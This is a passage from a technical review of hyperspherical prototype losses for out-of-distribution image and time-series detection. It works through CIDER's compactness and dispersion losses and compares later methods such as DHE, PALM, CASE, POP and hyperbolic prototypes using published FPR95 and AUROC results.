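The temperature τ determines how long the compactness loss keeps tightening a class. Consider a feature 21.35° from its own class's prototype, the average angle that Ming and colleagues measured, and at right angles to the other nine prototypes. Its cosine with its own prototype is 0.931. At τ = 0.1, the exponentials are exp(9.31) ≈ 11,090 for its own class and 1 for each of the others, so the probability of its own class is 11,090/11,099 = 0.999. At τ = 0.5, the exponentials are exp(1.86) = 6.44 and 1, and the probability is 6.44/15.44 = 0.42.

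The gradient that pulls a feature towards its prototype has size (1 − p) sin θ/τ, where p is the probability of the correct class and θ is the angle to the prototype.

| Ten classes | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 21.35° from own prototype | 0.0008 | 0.874 |
| Loss exactly on own prototype | 0.0004 | 0.797 |
| Pull at 21.35° from own prototype | 0.003 | 0.42 |
| Pull at 90° from own prototype and 21.35° from a wrong one | 10 | 1.9 |

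At τ = 0.1, the loss pulls a feature in the wrong cluster more than 3,000 times as strongly as one already near its prototype, so training nearly stops tightening a class once its images are roughly in place. At τ = 0.5 the ratio is between four and five, and the loss keeps tightening features that are clearly in the right cluster. The contrast is similar with 100 classes, where the feature 21.35° from its prototype is assigned to its correct class with probability 0.991 at τ = 0.1 and 0.061 at τ = 0.5.

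Ming and colleagues varied the temperature on CIFAR-100 and found that relatively small values, which pull less strongly on well-placed features, gave better detection. The experiment can't isolate the effect of tightening, because the temperature also changes how much weight training gives to misplaced images and how strongly the dispersion loss reacts.

### The dispersion loss

The dispersion loss involves only the prototypes:

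L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C−1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i·μ_j/τ) ].

For each class, it averages exp(cosine/τ) over all the other classes and takes the logarithm. With ten classes and τ = 0.1, different arrangements give these values:

| Arrangement of ten prototypes | L_dis |
|---|---|
| All at the same point | 10 |
| Five at one pole, five at the other | 9.19 |
| All at right angles | 0 |
| Simplex ETF (96.4° apart) | −1.11 |

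The simplex minimises L_dis whenever the space has enough dimensions for it. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, so L_dis is at least the average pairwise cosine divided by τ. That average can't fall below −1/(C−1). Both bounds hold with equality only if every pair has a cosine of −1/(C−1), which defines the simplex. The two-pole arrangement has the same average cosine as the simplex, but the exponentials of its coinciding pairs make the loss almost as high as if all ten classes coincided.

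The compactness loss also separates classes to some extent, since it pushes each feature away from the other prototypes, but this push fades before the classes are fully spread. At τ = 0.1, moving ten collapsed classes from right angles to the simplex barely lowers the compactness loss but lowers the dispersion loss by 1.11. If all pairs of prototypes have the same cosine, the slope of L_dis with respect to that cosine is always 1/τ, or 10 here, so the pressure to spread doesn't weaken as the classes move apart.

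The exponential also concentrates the loss on the closest pairs. If all ten prototypes are at right angles except for cat and dog, which are 60° apart, L_dis is 0.57, about five times the average cosine divided by τ. The dispersion that Ming and colleagues report, which is the average cosine converted to an angle, would be 89.4° for the same arrangement.

Unlike Wang and Isola's uniformity term, L_dis spreads class prototypes instead of individual images, so it doesn't conflict with tight classes.

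### One training step

CIDER's training repeats the following steps.

1. Take a batch of labelled images and make two random alterations of each. Ming and colleagues used 512 images, so a batch holds 1,024 views.
2. Pass each view through the encoder and a two-layer projection head, and normalize the 128 outputs. The result is z_i.
3. Update the prototype of the view's class c to a weighted mix of its old value and the new feature, α μ_c + (1−α) z_i, and normalize it again.
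4. Compute L_comp from the features and prototypes, and L_dis from the prototypes alone.
5. Adjust the encoder and the projection head to lower L = L_dis + λ_c L_comp, where λ_c balances the two losses.

A larger weight α in step 3 makes a prototype move more slowly. If μ_c = (1, 0) and a new feature is 53° away at (0.6, 0.8), the prototype turns 2.3° towards the feature when α = 0.95 and 26.6°, half the angle between them, when α = 0.5.

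Ming and colleagues used α = 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. Each prototype is a moving average, but at these values a single batch replaces almost all of it. A CIFAR-10 batch has about 102 views per class, and after 102 updates at α = 0.95 the old prototype contributes less than 1% to the new one. A CIFAR-100 batch has only about ten views per class, so more than half of the old prototype would remain at α = 0.95. At α = 0.5 almost none of it does, and roughly seven eighths of the new prototype comes from the last three views. On CIFAR-100, CIDER therefore pulls each feature towards a "centre" that is close to a blend of two or three recent images of the class, which makes it more like a contrastive loss than its formula suggests.

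Ming and colleagues point out that the prototypes are not trainable parameters, so the dispersion loss L_dis can't move them directly. It affects the network only through the new features that step 3 mixes into the prototypes. Lowering L_dis therefore changes the encoder so that features of different classes point in directions further apart.

CIDER needs fewer comparisons than SupCon. In a batch of 1,024 views, SupCon compares every view with every other, which takes more than a million similarities. CIDER compares each view with each prototype, which takes 10,240 similarities for CIFAR-10 and 102,400 for CIFAR-100. Because the prototypes carry information about classes that are rare in a batch, Ming and colleagues expected CIDER to depend less on batch size. CIDER beat SupCon at every batch size they tested.

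### Results on CIFAR-100

Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100 with CIDER and with SupCon. They trained both with the same embedding size, 500 epochs, batches of 512, an initial learning rate of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1. They computed OOD scores for both using Mahalanobis distance and KNN with k = 300. The table gives FPR95 in per cent on the usual five far-OOD sets.

| Loss and score | Average | SVHN | LSUN | Textures | iSUN | Places365 |
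|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon, Mahalanobis (SSD+) | 67.16 | 31.19 | 79.39 | 66.63 | 80.85 | 77.74 |
| SupCon, KNN (KNN+) | 60.22 | 39.23 | 48.99 | 57.15 | 74.99 | 80.74 |
| CIDER, KNN | 46.89 | 23.09 | 16.16 | 43.87 | 71.68 | 79.63 |
| CIDER, Mahalanobis | 44.39 | 16.68 | 11.07 | 40.06 | 73.82 | 80.34 |

With the score held fixed, CIDER lowers the average by 13.33 points under KNN and by 22.77 under Mahalanobis. The published abstract gives the gain over the best rival as 13.33 points. An earlier version gave 19.36 because CIDER's average with KNN was then 40.85%, while the KNN+ figure was the same in both versions.

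About half of the 13.33 points come from LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 48.99% to 16.16%. On Places365 and iSUN, CIDER still accepted more than 70% of the OOD images. The CIFAR test sets of OpenOOD v1.5 don't include LSUN or iSUN. On the other three sets, the gain over KNN+ averages 10.2 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on LSUN.

The margin is much smaller in AUROC, where CIDER with KNN scores 87.67%, KNN+ 86.14% and SSD+ 85.90%. Because the gain is 13 points in FPR95 but only 1.5 in AUROC, much of the improvement is near the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

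On Places365, CIDER's AUROC was 73.43%, below both KNN+ (77.58%) and the softmax baseline on a network trained with cross-entropy (74.21%). CIFAR-100 has classes such as sea, mountain, road and castle, so many scene photographs closely resemble one known class, and wider spacing between prototypes helps little with such inputs.

Across three further training runs, CIDER's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 averaged 46.45% with a standard deviation of 2.01 points, so its gain over KNN+ is much larger than the variation between runs. AUROC averaged 87.60% ± 1.03, which makes the 1.5-point advantage less certain. On Places365, AUROC was 72.97% ± 3.90, and the 4-point deficit against KNN+ is about one standard deviation.

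The choice of α also makes CIDER look slightly better than it should, because Ming and colleagues compared values on the same images they used for the final test. They averaged results over the five OOD test sets and found 0.5 best for CIFAR-100. That setting gives the main reported FPR95 of 46.89%, though other values were still competitive.

CIDER didn't reduce accuracy on the known classes. A linear classifier on its normalized features reached 75.35% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.11% for SupCon and 74.59% for cross-entropy. The cross-entropy network trained for 200 epochs instead of 500, so it differs from the other two in training length as well as loss.

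### Which of the two losses does the work?

Ming and colleagues trained the CIFAR-100 network with each loss alone and with both. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with accuracy on the known classes in the last column.

| Loss | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | SVHN | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 79.63 | 85.75 | 84.45 | 87.21 | 91.33 | 85.67 | 75.19 |
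| Dispersion only | 54.76 | 69.81 | 54.99 | 44.26 | 46.48 | 54.06 | 2.03 |
| Both | 73.43 | 96.33 | 82.98 | 90.42 | 95.16 | 87.67 | 75.35 |

Training with the dispersion loss alone fails because that loss does not compare images with their classes. The network classifies 2% of the images correctly, against 1% for guessing, and does worse than a random detector on two OOD sets. Training with the compactness loss alone matches the classification accuracy of the full method.

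Adding dispersion raises the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 2 points, from which Ming and colleagues conclude that dispersion is the key to strong detection. The evidence for this improvement comes largely from one test set, LSUN, where AUROC rose by 10.6 points. AUROC also rose by 3.8 points on SVHN and 3.2 on Textures, but fell by 1.5 on iSUN and 6.2 on Places365. Without LSUN, the average over the remaining four sets is 85.7% for compactness alone and 85.5% for both losses.

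The comparison also does not show where the gain over SupCon comes from. The compactness loss alone gives an average AUROC of 85.67%, slightly below the 86.14% of KNN+, so replacing image-to-image comparisons with prototypes does not improve AUROC by itself. The ablation does not report FPR95 for the compactness-only network, although CIDER's lead is largest on that measure.

### The angles on CIFAR-10

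Ming and colleagues also tested whether CIDER produces the geometry it aims for. On the CIFAR-10 test set, they measured dispersion, compactness and separability for networks trained with three losses. Separability is the average angle from an OOD feature to its nearest prototype, minus the same average for ID features. The last two columns below follow from their figures. The margin is half the angle between prototypes minus the angular radius of a class (t/2 − r), and the OOD angle is compactness plus separability.

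| Loss | Dispersion t | Compactness r | Separability | Margin at the midpoint | OOD angle to nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.17° | 24.53° | 12.04° | 9.1° | about 37° |
| SupCon | 75.50° | 22.08° | 29.86° | 15.7° | about 52° |
| CIDER | 87.53° | 21.35° | 42.51° | 22.4° | about 64° |

The margins are overestimates, because r here is an average radius and a detector that accepts 95% of ID images needs a larger one. Ranking the three losses by margin still gives the same order as ranking them by measured separability.

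CIDER's margin is 6.7° larger than SupCon's, with 6.0° coming from wider spacing between class centres and only 0.7° from tighter classes. Its prototypes are 87.53° apart, almost 9° less than the 96.4° of a ten-class simplex. That angle would be close to the 90° limit if it was measured on the encoder's non-negative features instead of the projection head's output.

Separability grows much faster than the margin, rising by 17.8° from cross-entropy to SupCon while the margin rises by 6.6°. The average OOD feature lies only about 3° beyond the midpoint between two classes under cross-entropy, 14° under SupCon and 20° under CIDER. Under CIDER, its angle to the nearest prototype averages 64°, about the same as for a point equally close to six of the ten classes. This average fits neither the assumption that OOD features fall between two classes nor the assumption that they lie at right angles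 to all of them.

CIFAR-100, the only near-OOD set in this measurement, had the lowest separability under all three losses, at 7.11°, 23.90° and 31.41°. SVHN reached 51.65° under CIDER. The gap for novel classes similar to the known ones is therefore likely to be smaller than an average over far-OOD sets.

### Better geometry without much better detection

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, CIDER has a 42% advantage over SupCon in separability, but Ming and colleagues' FPR95 results for the two methods on a ResNet-18 are much closer. Separability therefore does not seem to determine detection performance.

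| Loss | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon (SSD+) | 2.47 | 22.05 | 10.56 | 28.44 | 9.27 | 14.56 | 97.38 |
| SupCon (KNN+) | 2.70 | 23.05 | 7.89 | 24.56 | 10.11 | 13.66 | 97.22 |
| ProxyAnchor | 39.27 | 43.46 | 21.04 | 23.53 | 42.70 | 34.00 | 94.67 |
| CIDER | 2.89 | 23.88 | 5.45 | 20.21 | 12.33 | 12.95 | 97.26 |

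CIDER and SSD+ both use the Mahalanobis score here, so only the loss differs between them. CIDER's FPR95 is 1.6 points lower and its AUROC is 0.1 points lower. Across three runs on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 had a standard deviation of 1.31 points. Sun and colleagues had reported an FPR95 of 11.07% for their own KNN+ network on five sets with the same names, which is better than CIDER's.

Greater separability did not always lower FPR95. On SVHN, separability rose from 37.70° under SupCon to 51.65° under CIDER, but FPR95 also rose, from 2.47% to 2.89%. On Textures, separability rose by 6° and FPR95 by 3 points. LSUN and iSUN improved on both measures. Separability is a difference of averages, while FPR95 depends on the ID images farthest from their class and the OOD images closest to one. Increasing the typical OOD image's angle from 52° to 64° doesn't lower FPR95 if the detector was already rejecting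 that image.

CIDER's advantage is therefore mostly on CIFAR-100, where SupCon with KNN still had an average FPR95 of 60%, leaving more room for improvement.

### Averaged or learned prototypes

A network can also learn its prototypes by gradient descent, like the class weights of cross-entropy. Ming and colleagues compared this variant with the moving average over three runs on CIFAR-10. Learned prototypes gave an average FPR95 of 17.65% ± 2.36, compared with 12.57% ± 1.31 for the moving average. They attribute the difference to learned prototypes being more sensitive to their starting positions. About four points of the five-point difference come from iSUN, where FPR95 was 36.47% ± 8.93 with learned prototypes and 15.94% ± 4.56 with the moving average. Learned prototypes did slightly better on SVHN. The results favour the moving average, but they aren't conclusive with only three runs and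 such a large spread.

ProxyAnchor, a 2020 loss by Kim and others, comes from metric learning, where the aim is to retrieve similar images. It learns a vector for each class, called a proxy, and pulls images of that class towards it while pushing other images away. It has no term that compares proxies with each other. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 94.21%, close to CIDER's 94.58%, but its FPR95 was 34.00%, 21 points higher than CIDER's. Ming and colleagues credit CIDER's lower FPR95 to its dispersion loss.

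Part of the gap must come from something else, because removing the dispersion loss from CIDER lowered AUROC by only 2 points on CIFAR-100, and using learned prototypes raised FPR95 by 5 points on CIFAR-10. ProxyAnchor also weights its images differently and comes from a field that tunes losses for retrieval. The comparison still shows that two prototype losses with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in detection, so accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between them.

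### Other settings and larger images

Ming and colleagues varied the remaining settings on CIFAR-100. Results were fairly stable when the weight λ_c of the compactness loss was between 0.5 and 2, and best between 1 and 2. A high initial learning rate mattered more, as detection was worse at 0.1 than at the default 0.5. CIDER still had a lower FPR95 than SupCon on various test sets when ResNet-50 replaced ResNet-34. Varying the number of neighbours k in the score between 10 and 500 made little difference.

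For larger photographs they used ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. They started from a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, froze its first three residual blocks, and trained the last block and a projection head for ten epochs with a learning rate of 0.01, once with CIDER and once with SupCon. With KNN as the score, CIDER did better than SupCon on all four OOD sets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures).

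This setup favours neither loss, but it is a weak test of how CIDER scales. Both losses could change only the last block, so most of the network's features came from pre-training. A network pre-trained on ImageNet has also usually seen labelled images of the 900 classes left out of ImageNet-100, which may include things that appear in the OOD photographs. The centres of 100 classes can form a simplex in the projection head's 128 output dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show how the dispersion loss behaves when there are more classes than dimensions.

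## What do later objectives gain by changing the prototypes?

CIDER moves its prototypes throughout training, gives each class only one, and reserves no part of the sphere for unfamiliar inputs. Later methods change one or more of these choices. Papers that compare these methods with CIDER on CIFAR-100 report an FPR95 at least five points lower than CIDER's, which varies by about two points between training runs. Most of the gains are on far-OOD images, and the results on near-OOD images are mixed.

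### Spreading the prototypes before training

Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek introduced fixed prototypes in *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks* (2019), which covered classification and regression, not novelty detection. Before training, they spread the class prototypes over the sphere by reducing each prototype's largest cosine with any other. They trained the network on the loss (1 − cos θ)², where θ is the angle between a feature and its class prototype. This loss needs no term for the other classes because the prototypes are already far apart.

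Zou and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to novelty detection in a method called DHE (discriminative hyperspherical embedding), which has three steps.

1. Average the features of each class to get starting prototypes.
2. Move the prototypes, without training the network, to minimise an angular spread loss.
3. Freeze the prototypes and train the network with a loss that has the same formula as CIDER's compactness loss.

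For C classes and a temperature t, the angular spread loss is

L_as = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C−1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp( (μ_i·μ_j + 1/(C−1))² / t ) ].

It is zero only when the prototypes form a simplex, where every pair has a cosine of −1/(C−1). CIDER's dispersion loss has the same optimum, but training may end before the prototypes are fully spread. Harun and colleagues get the same spacing by building a fixed simplex into the network.

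### Does more dispersion lower the false positive rate?

Zou and colleagues support DHE with a theorem that ties the false positive rate to the ratio of within-class to between-prototype distances. Suppose ID scores have mean E and standard deviation σ, and the detector may reject at most a share α of ID inputs. They state in a lemma that every allowed threshold is at or below E − σ/√α, which for α = 0.05 is 4.47 standard deviations below the mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, shows that this threshold is safe for any distribution, but not that higher ones are unsafe. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold only 1.64 standard deviations below the mean rejects 5% of ID inputs, and the lemma's threshold rejects about four in a million. The theorem therefore describes a much more permissive detector than the one FPR95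 measures.

The theorem's statement doesn't link OOD features to the spacing of the prototypes, which the next step needs. We can get a result of the same form by adding two assumptions. Let D be the distance from an OOD feature to the nearest prototype, and let d be the largest distance the detector accepts. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the detector accepts an OOD feature is at most d times the average of 1/D. If d is proportional to the distances within classes, and the average of 1/D is inversely proportional to the distance between prototypes, this bound is proportional to the theorem's ratio.

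The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which requires OOD features to move away from the known classes whenever the prototypes move apart. A fox that looks mostly like a dog violates this assumption. Even when both assumptions hold, the ratio is only an upper bound on the false positive rate.

The theorem also predicts smaller gains than DHE achieved. For 100 classes, moving prototypes from right angles to a simplex increases their distance by only 0.5%, but DHE lowered FPR95 by 11% in relative terms. For dispersion alone to explain this, CIDER's prototypes would have to be only about 78° apart on average.

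### Checking the 5.37-point gain

The claimed gain of 5.37 points matches Zou and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, where DHE with the KNN score had an FPR95 of 43.52% and CIDER had 48.89%. Both methods used a ResNet-34 trained for 500 epochs and were tested on the five far-OOD sets of Ming and colleagues. AUROC rose by only 0.4 points, from 87.39% with CIDER to 87.82% with DHE.

The size of the gain depends on which CIDER result we compare with. Ming and colleagues reported 46.89% for CIDER with KNN, which reduces the gain to 3.4 points. With the Mahalanobis score, they reported 44.39%, slightly better than DHE's 44.61%, but Zou and colleagues measured 49.37% for CIDER with the same score.

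The main comparison for DHE includes no spread over training runs. If DHE varies as much between runs as CIDER, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the gain of 5.37 points is a little under two standard deviations. A real improvement is therefore plausible but not certain.

DHE more clearly saves training time. An epoch took 50 seconds with DHE or SupCon and 131 seconds with CIDER. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to CIDER constantly updating its prototypes.

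### Several prototypes per class

A single prototype fits a varied class badly. Suppose a class of birds contains ostriches and songbirds, and their features form two groups 80° apart, each with a radius of 20°. A prototype midway between them is 40° from the centre of each group, so a detector needs a radius of 60° to accept all the birds. If the prototypes of ten classes form a simplex, the midpoint between any two is 48.2° from each, so the detector would also accept inputs halfway between birds and another class. With one prototype per group, each would need a radius of only 20°. Training with a single prototype can close the gap between the groups, but only by removing the information that distinguishes ostriches from songbirds.

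*Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) introduces PALM, which models each class as a mixture of several von Mises-Fisher distributions, each with its own prototype. During training, an assignment step gives each image soft weights over the prototypes of its class, favouring pairs in which image and prototype are among each other's nearest neighbours. The prototypes then move towards the images assigned to them.

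The loss replaces CIDER's single exponential with a weighted sum of exponentials over a class's prototypes. For example, an ostrich might have a cosine of 0.95 with one bird prototype and 0.2 with another. With equal weights and τ = 0.1, more than 99.9% of the pull then comes from the nearer prototype. The same behaviour was a weakness in the version of SupCon that averages inside the logarithm, because it let a class stay scattered, but here it lets each group of birds tighten around its own prototype.

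*Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes, 2025) compares publicly released CIDER and PALM networks on CIFAR-100, using the KNN score for both. PALM, with six prototypes per class, had a lower FPR95 than CIDER (38.27% versus 43.24%) and a higher AUROC on near-OOD images (78.96% versus 75.43%). The near-OOD gain is notable because the usual far-OOD comparisons don't measure it. The test used one released network per method, so it can't show how much the results vary between runs.

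A KNN score already works for a class that forms several groups, since it needs only a few training images near the test image. PALM's gain under KNN must therefore come from how its loss shapes the features, not from a better description of the classes at test time.

### Learned centres and another separation loss

In *CASE* (2024), Feng, Jin and Wang returned to learning prototypes by gradient descent. They argue that prototypes estimated from a batch, as in CIDER, can be inaccurate when the batch holds few images of a class, and that fixed prototypes can't adapt to similarities between classes.

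Feng and colleagues' compactness loss is a softmax over the squared distances between the normalized feature and the normalized centres, each divided by a scale s that the network computes for each image. On the sphere, this is normalized softmax with a temperature of s/2. Their separability loss averages the exponential of the squared distance over all pairs of centres. It is meant to push the centres apart, but minimising the printed formula would pull them together, so the exponent needs a minus sign.

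They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 five times and tested it on nine OOD sets with the ODIN score.

| Training loss | FPR95 | AUROC | ID test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 52.58 | 87.65 | 26.22 |
| Separability only | 94.35 | 48.51 | 99.06 |
| Both (CASE) | 47.34 ± 0.93 | 88.70 ± 0.10 | 25.44 ± 0.46 |

The separability loss lowers FPR95 by 5.2 points, more than five times the standard deviation between runs. This is better evidence that an explicit separation term helps than the CIDER ablation provides, because most of the gain in that ablation came from one test set.

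The same experiments count against the idea that maximal dispersion is what matters. CESED, an earlier method by Feng and others, fixes evenly spread centres before training. Its FPR95 of 52.47% is close to that of the compactness loss with learned centres and five points higher than CASE's. A second table in the paper gives 59.67% for CESED with the same detection score, so the size of the gap between CESED and CASE is uncertain, but CASE does better in both tables.

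Feng and colleagues did not test CIDER, and some of their baselines did much worse than in the original papers. In their experiments, LogitNorm with ODIN had an FPR95 of 50.75% on CIFAR-10, whereas Wei and colleagues reported 13.0% using a different network and test sets. CASE also did worse than Generalized ODIN on CIFAR-10 (20.18% against 17.10%), though it did better by 24 points on CIFAR-100.

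### A place for unfamiliar inputs

The methods described so far arrange only the known classes. Two others also specify where unfamiliar inputs should go, one using extra prototypes and the other using real outlier images.

Prototypical Outlier Proxy (POP) fixes the classifier's weights before training and adds a few weight vectors that belong to no class (Gong, Chen and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy*, 2025). The softmax includes these vectors as if they were classes, so training pushes every image away from them without using any outlier data.

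Gong and colleagues place the vectors using a tree of class labels in which, for example, cat and dog share a branch. The distance d between two classes is the height of their lowest common ancestor, and the cosine between their prototypes is 1/(d + 1). Two classes at d = 1 are 60° apart, and the most distant pair in CIFAR-10, at d = 3, is 75.5° apart. The outlier prototypes are at d = 4, 78.5° from every class. POP thus places all its prototypes less than 90° apart, while DHE spreads them as widely as possible.

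The hierarchical arrangement worked much better than random orthogonal prototypes. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 16.53% with the hierarchy and 32.43% with random prototypes. On CIFAR-100, it was 47.82% and 63.06%, respectively. Wider spacing alone therefore does not guarantee better detection. With the hierarchy, adding both the outlier prototypes and a loss that penalises mistakes between distant classes more heavily lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 54.56% to 47.82%. Either addition alone lowered it by at most 2.5 points.

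POP's score is the largest cosine multiplied by the feature's length before normalization. Haas and colleagues also found this length useful. POP was trained for 100 epochs, a fifth as many as CIDER.

The near-OOD results depend on the training data. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, POP accepted 32.2% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 37.3% for the best rival. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 images was 66.9%, worse than plain MSP's 59.1%. Its average with CIFAR-100 as the ID data was still 6.3 points better than the best rival's, mainly because of the handwritten digits in MNIST. Gong and colleagues didn't test CIDER and don't report the spread between runs for detection. Their ablation also gives 21.25% for the full method on CIFAR-10, while their main results give 16.53%, a 4.7-point difference that is as large as some of the gains in this literature.

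The second method requires outlier images during training. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from outlier exposure, an established technique that trains a classifier to give uniform probabilities on a large set of outlier images. They add a separation loss for the normalized feature z of each outlier:

L_sep = (1/C) Σ_i |z·w_i|,

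where w_i is the normalized weight vector of class i. The loss is zero when z is at right angles to every class weight. Wu and colleagues reason that neural collapse leaves ID features in at most C dimensions, so outliers can occupy the unused ones. A further clustering loss, −z·w_y, pulls each ID feature towards the weight of its own class.

The results are for a WideResNet-40-2 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on the five usual far-OOD sets. The experiments used 300,000 outliers from a large collection of small web images.

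| Losses added to cross-entropy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 37.77 | 92.21 |
| Outlier exposure and clustering | 39.91 | 91.22 |
| Outlier exposure and separation | 33.30 | 93.42 |
| All three | 29.47 | 94.00 |

Clustering the known classes more tightly helped only when training also gave the outliers a separate region. Placing the outliers at right angles to the class weights mattered too. When Wu and colleagues instead pushed outliers to a large Euclidean distance from the class weights, FPR95 was 43.20%, worse than with outlier exposure alone.

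They also found that in an ordinary network, trained without the separation loss, unseen OOD features had an average cosine of 0.47 with the weight vector of the predicted class, an angle of about 62°. Individual OOD features evidently lean towards some class, although Ben Ammar and colleagues had found the mean OOD feature at right angles to the class means. Training with the separation loss reduced the average cosine to practically zero, even though the test images came from different datasets than the training outliers.

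The method needs spare feature dimensions. A WideResNet-40-2 has 128 features, so 100 classes leave only 28 dimensions free. In a narrower network with 64 features, which leaves none free, the improvement over outlier exposure fell from 8.3 points to 2.2. The architecture matters at least as much as the loss. With all three losses, FPR95 on a ResNet-18 was 50.34%, worse than several of the reported results for CIDER, which needs no outliers, on a ResNet-34.

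### Prototypes in hyperbolic space

On a sphere, the distance between prototypes has an upper limit. Hyperbolic space has none, and Kasarla and colleagues, whose work appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2026, use it to arrange classes in a tree. They work in the Poincaré ball, the set of points with length below one, where the distance between x and y is

d(x, y) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)) ).

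Distances grow rapidly towards the edge. Two points at right angles are 1.68 apart if both have length 0.5, and 6.64 apart if both have length 0.95. For the second pair, the path through the centre is only slightly longer, at 7.33. This is similar to a tree, where a path between two leaves has to go back through a shared branch.

Kasarla and colleagues first place all classes and groups of classes in the ball so that hyperbolic distances match distances in the tree. A second term keeps all nodes at the same level of the tree equally far from the centre, because earlier methods tended to push small branches inwards. They then freeze the class prototypes and train the network with cross-entropy, using the negative distance to each prototype as the logit. A feature near the centre is about equally far from all classes, so it gets nearly uniform probabilities. The network can therefore map unfamiliar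 inputs near the centre without training on outlier data.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and a 128-dimensional projection head, the hyperbolic method had an FPR95 of 35.83%, compared with 43.24% for CIDER and 38.27% for PALM. The comparison isn't fully matched, because the hyperbolic result averages three runs while the other two come from single released networks. The hyperbolic method also uses the class hierarchy, which CIDER and PALM don't have.

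On near-OOD images, the hyperbolic loss reached an AUROC of 78.50%, level with PALM. This was almost no improvement over an ordinary cross-entropy network in the same paper, which reached 78.45% with KNN. The hyperbolic loss did help when Kasarla and colleagues trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and treated the other half as unknown. FPR95 fell from 59.84% to 54.16%, and AUROC rose from 77.83% to 82.55%. In that test, the unknown classes belong to the same kind of hierarchy as the known ones.

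The gains don't extend to every score on larger images. With 100 ImageNet classes as the ID data, the hyperbolic method had a worse FPR95 under KNN than cross-entropy (45.74% versus 37.13%), although its near-OOD AUROC was better (87.86% versus 81.11%).

### Time series

Almost all the evidence on these losses comes from photographs. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) instead presents HyperTF, a method for recordings such as heart traces and motion-sensor data. One encoder processes the signal over time and another processes its frequencies. Each has its own projection head, but both use the same learned class prototypes and the normalized softmax loss. An additional loss term, one minus the cosine between the two features, keeps them aligned. HyperTF can be trained with or without outlier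 data.

Lunardi and colleagues used 158 datasets from two public archives, UCR (one channel per recording) and UEA (several channels). They treated each dataset in turn as ID and all the others as OOD. Near-OOD datasets are those of the same type as the ID dataset, for example when both contain heart traces. Without outlier data, HyperTF had a near-OOD FPR95 of 12.91% on UCR and 6.05% on UEA, compared with 15.38% and 13.81% for CIDER.

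These results use the Mahalanobis++ score of Müller and Hein. With the same score, SupCon had 12.93% on UCR, which removes HyperTF's advantage there, but HyperTF keeps its advantage on UEA, where SupCon had 10.03%. With a nearest-neighbour score, HyperTF had 16.76% on UCR, worse than both CIDER and SupCon with KNN (14.45%).

The ablation on UEA shows which changes helped. The figures are near-OOD FPR95.

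| Training | KNN | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 20.71 | 11.22 |
| Normalized softmax | 11.64 | 9.05 |
| With two crops per signal and an input projection | 10.15 | 5.87 |
| Adding a further compactness loss | 10.80 | 5.92 |
| Adding CIDER's separation loss | 12.46 | 6.54 |
| Frequency encoder and alignment, without these two losses | 7.94 | 6.19 |

Normalizing features and prototypes brought the largest gain under KNN. Lunardi and colleagues left out CIDER's separation loss, which made detection slightly worse under both KNN and Mahalanobis++, the score used for the main results. The frequency encoder helped under KNN but not under Mahalanobis++.

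### The same baseline in three papers

Three of these papers report an FPR95 for CIDER on CIFAR-100, and the values differ by almost nine points.

| Method | CIDER | New method | Network | Outlier data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHE (Zou and colleagues) | 48.89 | 43.52 | ResNet-34 | no |
| PALM (in Kasarla and colleagues) | 43.24 | 38.27 | ResNet | no |
| Hyperbolic prototypes (Kasarla and colleagues) | 43.24 | 35.83 | ResNet | no |
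| Feature separation (Wu and colleagues) | 52.08 | 29.47 | WideResNet-40-2 | yes |

CIDER's results vary between papers by more than any method without outlier data improves on CIDER. Much of this variation comes from differences in the experiments. Zou and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested on the five far-OOD sets of the original CIDER paper, while Kasarla and colleagues followed OpenOOD, which uses different test sets and defines FPR95 differently. A reader can therefore compare the two middle columns within a row but not between papers. For example, DHE's 43.52% and PALM's 38.27% don't show that PALM is better, and Zou and colleagues cite PALM but don't test it.

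Even the ranking of older methods differs between papers. Ming and colleagues found CIDER 13 points better than SupCon with KNN on CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues list SupCon with KNN as the better of the two, at 45.20% against 52.08% for CIDER, but they ran CIDER themselves and took the SupCon figure from another paper.

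## Do angular margins from face recognition help reject unknown classes?

Angular margin losses differ from normalized softmax only in lowering the logit of the correct class during training, so a feature has to move closer to its class before the loss becomes small. Face recognition systems trained this way are much better at telling apart people who were not in the training data, which makes these losses an obvious candidate for novelty detection. However, there is little direct evidence that they help a classifier reject unknown classes, and the clearest test uses text instead of images.

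### People who are missing from the training data

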